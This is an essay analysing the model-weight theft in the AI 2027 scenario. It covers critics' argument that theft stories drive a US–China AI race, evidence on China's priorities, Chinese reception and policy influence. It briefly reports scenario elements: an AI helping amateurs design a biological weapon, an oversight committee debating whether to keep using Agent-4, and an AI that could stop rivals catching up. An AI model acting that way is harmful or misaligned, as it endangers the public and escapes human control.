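The theft matters so much in *AI 2027* because AI improves so fast. The team thinks progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower. At that speed, a six-month delay would matter about as much as a five-week delay does in the story. Even if China had stolen nothing, DeepCent's multiplier would then be around 15 when OpenBrain's reached 25, and China would gain relatively little by stealing the latest model.

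AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out what the team thinks governments should do, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did not act. In the scenario, they delay it until 2040. A few months' lead would matter less over such a period than it does in 2027, but a theft could still endanger their agreement by making either government think the other was cheating.

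If Chinese leaders continue to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, Alexander expects them to accept being a year or two behind in models and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. They would still want American secrets and chips, but they would have less reason to risk a major operation against one company to steal a model they expected to match eventually.

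Fast progress could also reach a limit. In an example from *AI 2027*, ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, a developer would reach them in 18 to 37 days. If this happened to OpenBrain, DeepCent could catch up over the following months without stealing anything. But by then OpenBrain might already have an AI that could prevent this.

Without the theft, the United States would lack its immediate reason for the February cyberattacks, and DeepCent would probably be further behind when the committee votes. China would still have nationalised its AI research, and its leaders would still have talked about blockading Taiwan. American officials would still fear losing to China, and at the pace of AI progress *AI 2027* assumes, they would have reason to worry about a rival four or even six months behind.

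## Do theft stories lock readers into a US–China race?

In *AI 2027*, American officials would fear losing to China even if China had stolen nothing. Some critics think that stories of this kind create the same fear in real officials. Applied to weight theft, their argument has four steps. Stories cast China as the thief and America as the victim. Readers conclude that a race is already under way and that no agreement with China would hold. Governments then adopt policies meant to win the race. China responds by racing too, so the story comes true even if it was wrong when it was published.

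This worry predates the scenarios. In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, describes how people who think they are competing come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them, and stop seeing AI research as something countries could do together.

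Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

Lindsay (2025), who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, is harsher in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at roughly zero. He quotes the fears of defence officials in *AI 2027* and argues that AI companies and defence contractors profit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. Lindsay also complains that discussions of cyber threats exaggerate catastrophic war and neglect espionage, which is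 less dramatic but much more common. Because the theft in *AI 2027* is an act of espionage, it is one of the scenario's more believable events by that standard.

### Who steals, and who refuses to negotiate

The first step is only partly true of *AI 2027*. China steals the model and America steals nothing from DeepCent, but the American government sabotages DeepCent, plans strikes on Chinese data centres and turns down a treaty that might have saved everyone. A reader who finishes the race ending could reasonably blame the American government.

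A reader who skims AI 2027 will probably miss China's first attempt to negotiate, in August 2027, because it gets only half a sentence, while the theft has its own chapter heading and a long technical explanation.

The *AI 2027* team replies that it was predicting, not recommending, and that it thinks slowing down is the better choice. This answers the charge that the team wants a race, but the forecast may still encourage one, just as an economist who predicts a bank run can help start it without wanting it to happen.

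Defenders can also point out that the slowdown ending includes an agreement between the two countries. But the Communist Party loses power in that ending, so the agreement would do little to reassure a reader in Beijing.

A better reply is that leaving out the theft would also mislead readers. States do spy on technology companies, and a forecast in which none of them tried to steal the most valuable software in the world would be hard to believe. This justifies including a theft, but it doesn't settle who should commit it or what readers should learn about everyone else.

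### Is Beijing racing towards general AI?

A story that depicts a US–China AI race is misleading about the race only if China isn't racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that it isn't, based largely on interviews with specialists on Chinese policy. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. When the article came out that spring, Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

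Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing towards other goals, namely efficiency, wide adoption and use in physical machines, partly because they are short of chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

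The article isn't an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its writer is his co-author. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also cite both of them when they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in an all-out race.

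Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, disagrees. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Some evidence supports his view. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Both reports suggest that Beijing takes AI seriously, but they don't show that it is trying to build superintelligence first.

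The specialists' account of China is close to the one in *AI 2027*, up to a point. In the story, Beijing puts manufacturing first until mid-2026, when it starts merging the country's AI research. So evidence about China's priorities in 2025 doesn't contradict the scenario. Evidence from late 2026 is more damaging, because the change should have started by then. Beijing could have changed its mind in secret, but merging a whole industry would be hard to hide. The *AI 2027* team could also say that the change is late. If events since April 2025 had moved at 65% of the story's speed, as progress did in 2025, China would change course in early 2027.

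The specialists' evidence gives more reason to doubt a US–China race than to doubt a theft. Even if they are right, China might still steal a model to use in its factories or its army.

### What a reader could conclude from a theft

Neither Lindsay nor Transformer measures what people believe after reading a theft story. A reader could easily finish *AI 2027* convinced that China cheats and America has to hurry, though a theft can also be a reason not to race.

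*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing often claim that China would race whatever America did. The theft of Agent-2 doesn't support this claim. China steals the model from OpenBrain, an American company, and would have had no Agent-2 to steal if OpenBrain had stopped at Agent-1. Kokotajlo now reasons similarly. In an interview about *AI 2040*, he argued that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which depends heavily on it.

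His argument is weaker if Chinese companies can make most advances without American help, because they might then use the time to catch up and overtake. But anyone who believes China keeps up mainly by stealing should find his argument fairly persuasive.

Theft also makes a lead less valuable. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage in AI. If they are right, a country that cuts corners on safety to get ahead takes on all the added risk for a lead of only a few months.

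Countries can make useful agreements even while they spy on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with arms control treaties. They checked compliance with satellites instead of relying on goodwill. *AI 2040* proposes a deal that also relies on verification. Each country could inspect the other's large data centres, and AI companies would publish how they train their models, which would leave fewer secrets to steal.

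### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

Many Chinese readers never heard about the theft. One survey examined nine Chinese-language pieces about *AI 2027*, most of them from the first few days after its release. An article on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline of the scenario but removed everything about China. Somebody uploaded the first part of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander to the video site Bilibili, but not the later sections, which included the one on the race with China.

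Smaller outlets wrote more freely. One blogger described Chinese intelligence stealing the weights but referred to China by a nickname. Another writer covered the theft and Taiwan in a post that presented the whole scenario as science fiction and had 24 views after two weeks.

The liveliest discussion took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about *AI 2027* had more than 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the team had written the scenario to influence American policy. A few wanted China to take a harder line with the United States or take over Taiwan.

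Those last comments are the closest thing to direct evidence that such a story can make Chinese readers more hostile. But they are a handful of anonymous posts, and the people who posted them may have held the same views long before they read the story.

The omissions are hard to interpret. The *AI 2027* website itself remained accessible in China, even though the Communist Party falls in one of its endings, so the writers and editors may have been censoring themselves. The survey suggests that the light censorship could mean Beijing didn't yet see competition over AGI as a matter of national security, which would support the specialists who think China isn't racing. But most of these pieces had few readers, so censors may not have bothered with them.

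By 2026, prominent Chinese institutions were writing about the US–China AI rivalry in a more conciliatory tone than the angrier Zhihu users. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the May summit for making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Universities close to the government have reason to sound conciliatory after a summit, so their tone is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think about spying.

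### Thieves and bystanders outside the story

*AI 2027* gives two sentences to Russia's attempt to steal Agent-2 and mentions theft by terrorists only as a fear. In July 2027, an outside evaluator finds that a modified Agent-3-mini can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. A country with no hope of winning an AI race might worry more about terrorists stealing the weights than about China stealing them, but *AI 2027* leaves open whether any gang or extremist group tries.

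Insiders appear in the story mainly as China's helpers, but two real cases don't fit a contest between the US and China very well. Linwei Ding took Google's files for his own start-up, and the engineer accused of spying on OpenAI allegedly had a Saudi contact.

America never steals a Chinese model in *AI 2027*, because it is always ahead or about to be. Players in a RAND exercise considered stealing China's model as soon as it was the better one. A scenario with the roles reversed would help readers see that countries steal because they are behind, and would make them less likely to treat theft as a Chinese habit.

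American allies have almost no say in what happens. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about Agent-2. In August 2027, the United States gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3 to build goodwill. Two months later, these allies discover it was already obsolete. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Only Americans sit on the committee that decides whether to slow down, although the wrong decision kills people everywhere.

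The real US–China rivalry already affects third countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American efforts to hold back Chinese AI have disrupted supply chains around the world. It isn't obvious whether these countries should fear a Chinese theft. Having a second supplier of advanced AI would make them less dependent on America, but if the stolen model were unsafe, another copy of it would put them in more danger.

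*AI 2040* gives other countries a larger part, but a risky one. The US would build new data centres in places like Mongolia, and China in places like Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

The two-country story also hides competition within America. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is trying to beat its American competitors as well as China. But after the theft, officials can blame China for the hurry, which makes it harder to notice that OpenBrain was already hurrying.

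### Did these stories change policy?

An official's agreement with a theft story doesn't show that the story influenced policy. The official may have held the same opinion before reading it, or the writers may have taken the opinion from officials. Dates help rule out influence in some cases.

| Date | Race language or policy | Main theft scenarios published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's Sam Altman tells American intelligence officials that China has started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | None |
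| 2018 | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warns the Senate about falling behind Chinese competitors | None |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips | None |
| November 2024 | A commission that advises Congress recommends a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI | *Situational Awareness* |
| January 2025 | Biden's officials tell Axios that they planned every move to stop China from winning in AI | *Situational Awareness* |
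| Summer 2025 | The first line of Trump's AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance | *Situational Awareness*, Clymer's story, *AI 2027* |

American leaders had been talking about an AI race with China for seven years before *Situational Awareness* and almost eight before *AI 2027*. The idea can't have started with these stories, but they may have spread it or made it more vivid.

The evidence of influence is stronger for Aschenbrenner. The commission made its recommendation five months after he predicted a government AGI project and argued for one. Transformer includes his essays in its history of how the race idea took hold in Washington, but doesn't mention *AI 2027*. Still, the comparison with the Manhattan Project had been around since at least 2017, so the commission could have got it elsewhere.

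Vice President Vance, the best-known official reader of *AI 2027*, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, the members of OpenBrain's oversight committee who want to keep using Agent-4 make much the same argument. But in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The scenario may have made him more worried about AI without changing his mind about China.

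Members of Congress from both parties talk the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both saying at a May 2025 hearing that America should beat China in AI. The hearing took place a month after *AI 2027* appeared, but politicians had used such language for years. Representative Khanna's letters of September 2026 are more relevant because he asked specifically about stolen weights. But by then he had seen months of news about Chinese distillation and break-ins at AI companies, which would have been reason enough to write them.

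American policy is also a poor match for the stories. Somebody alarmed by the theft of Agent-2 would want heavily guarded data centres and fewer advanced chips in China. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that arms-race talk has mainly led politicians to give up regulation at home, and the Trump administration has allowed more chip sales to China. Those policies suit companies that want fewer rules and more customers. Such companies didn't need a story about stolen weights to use the threat of China in their lobbying. Transformer describes several using it, including in a campaign backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz against a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests.

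### Has the prophecy started to come true?

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold. The worry is reasonable, but the critics' own evidence suggests this hasn't happened yet. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, and nine years later the same critics say China still isn't racing towards superintelligence. Beijing may pay less attention to American stories than the critics fear, or it may not react until AI is much more powerful.

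Talk of a US–China race can do harm even if it doesn't start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for joining two Chinese scientists on a panel to call for cooperation on AI regulation. These are anecdotes, but they show how people who want an agreement can lose influence in both countries.

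Even so, Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Before a session planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw little trust between the two countries and didn't expect a treaty, but it saw a possible opening to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The incident channel announced that month would at least give an American president a way to contact Beijing after an alarm like the one at OpenBrain.
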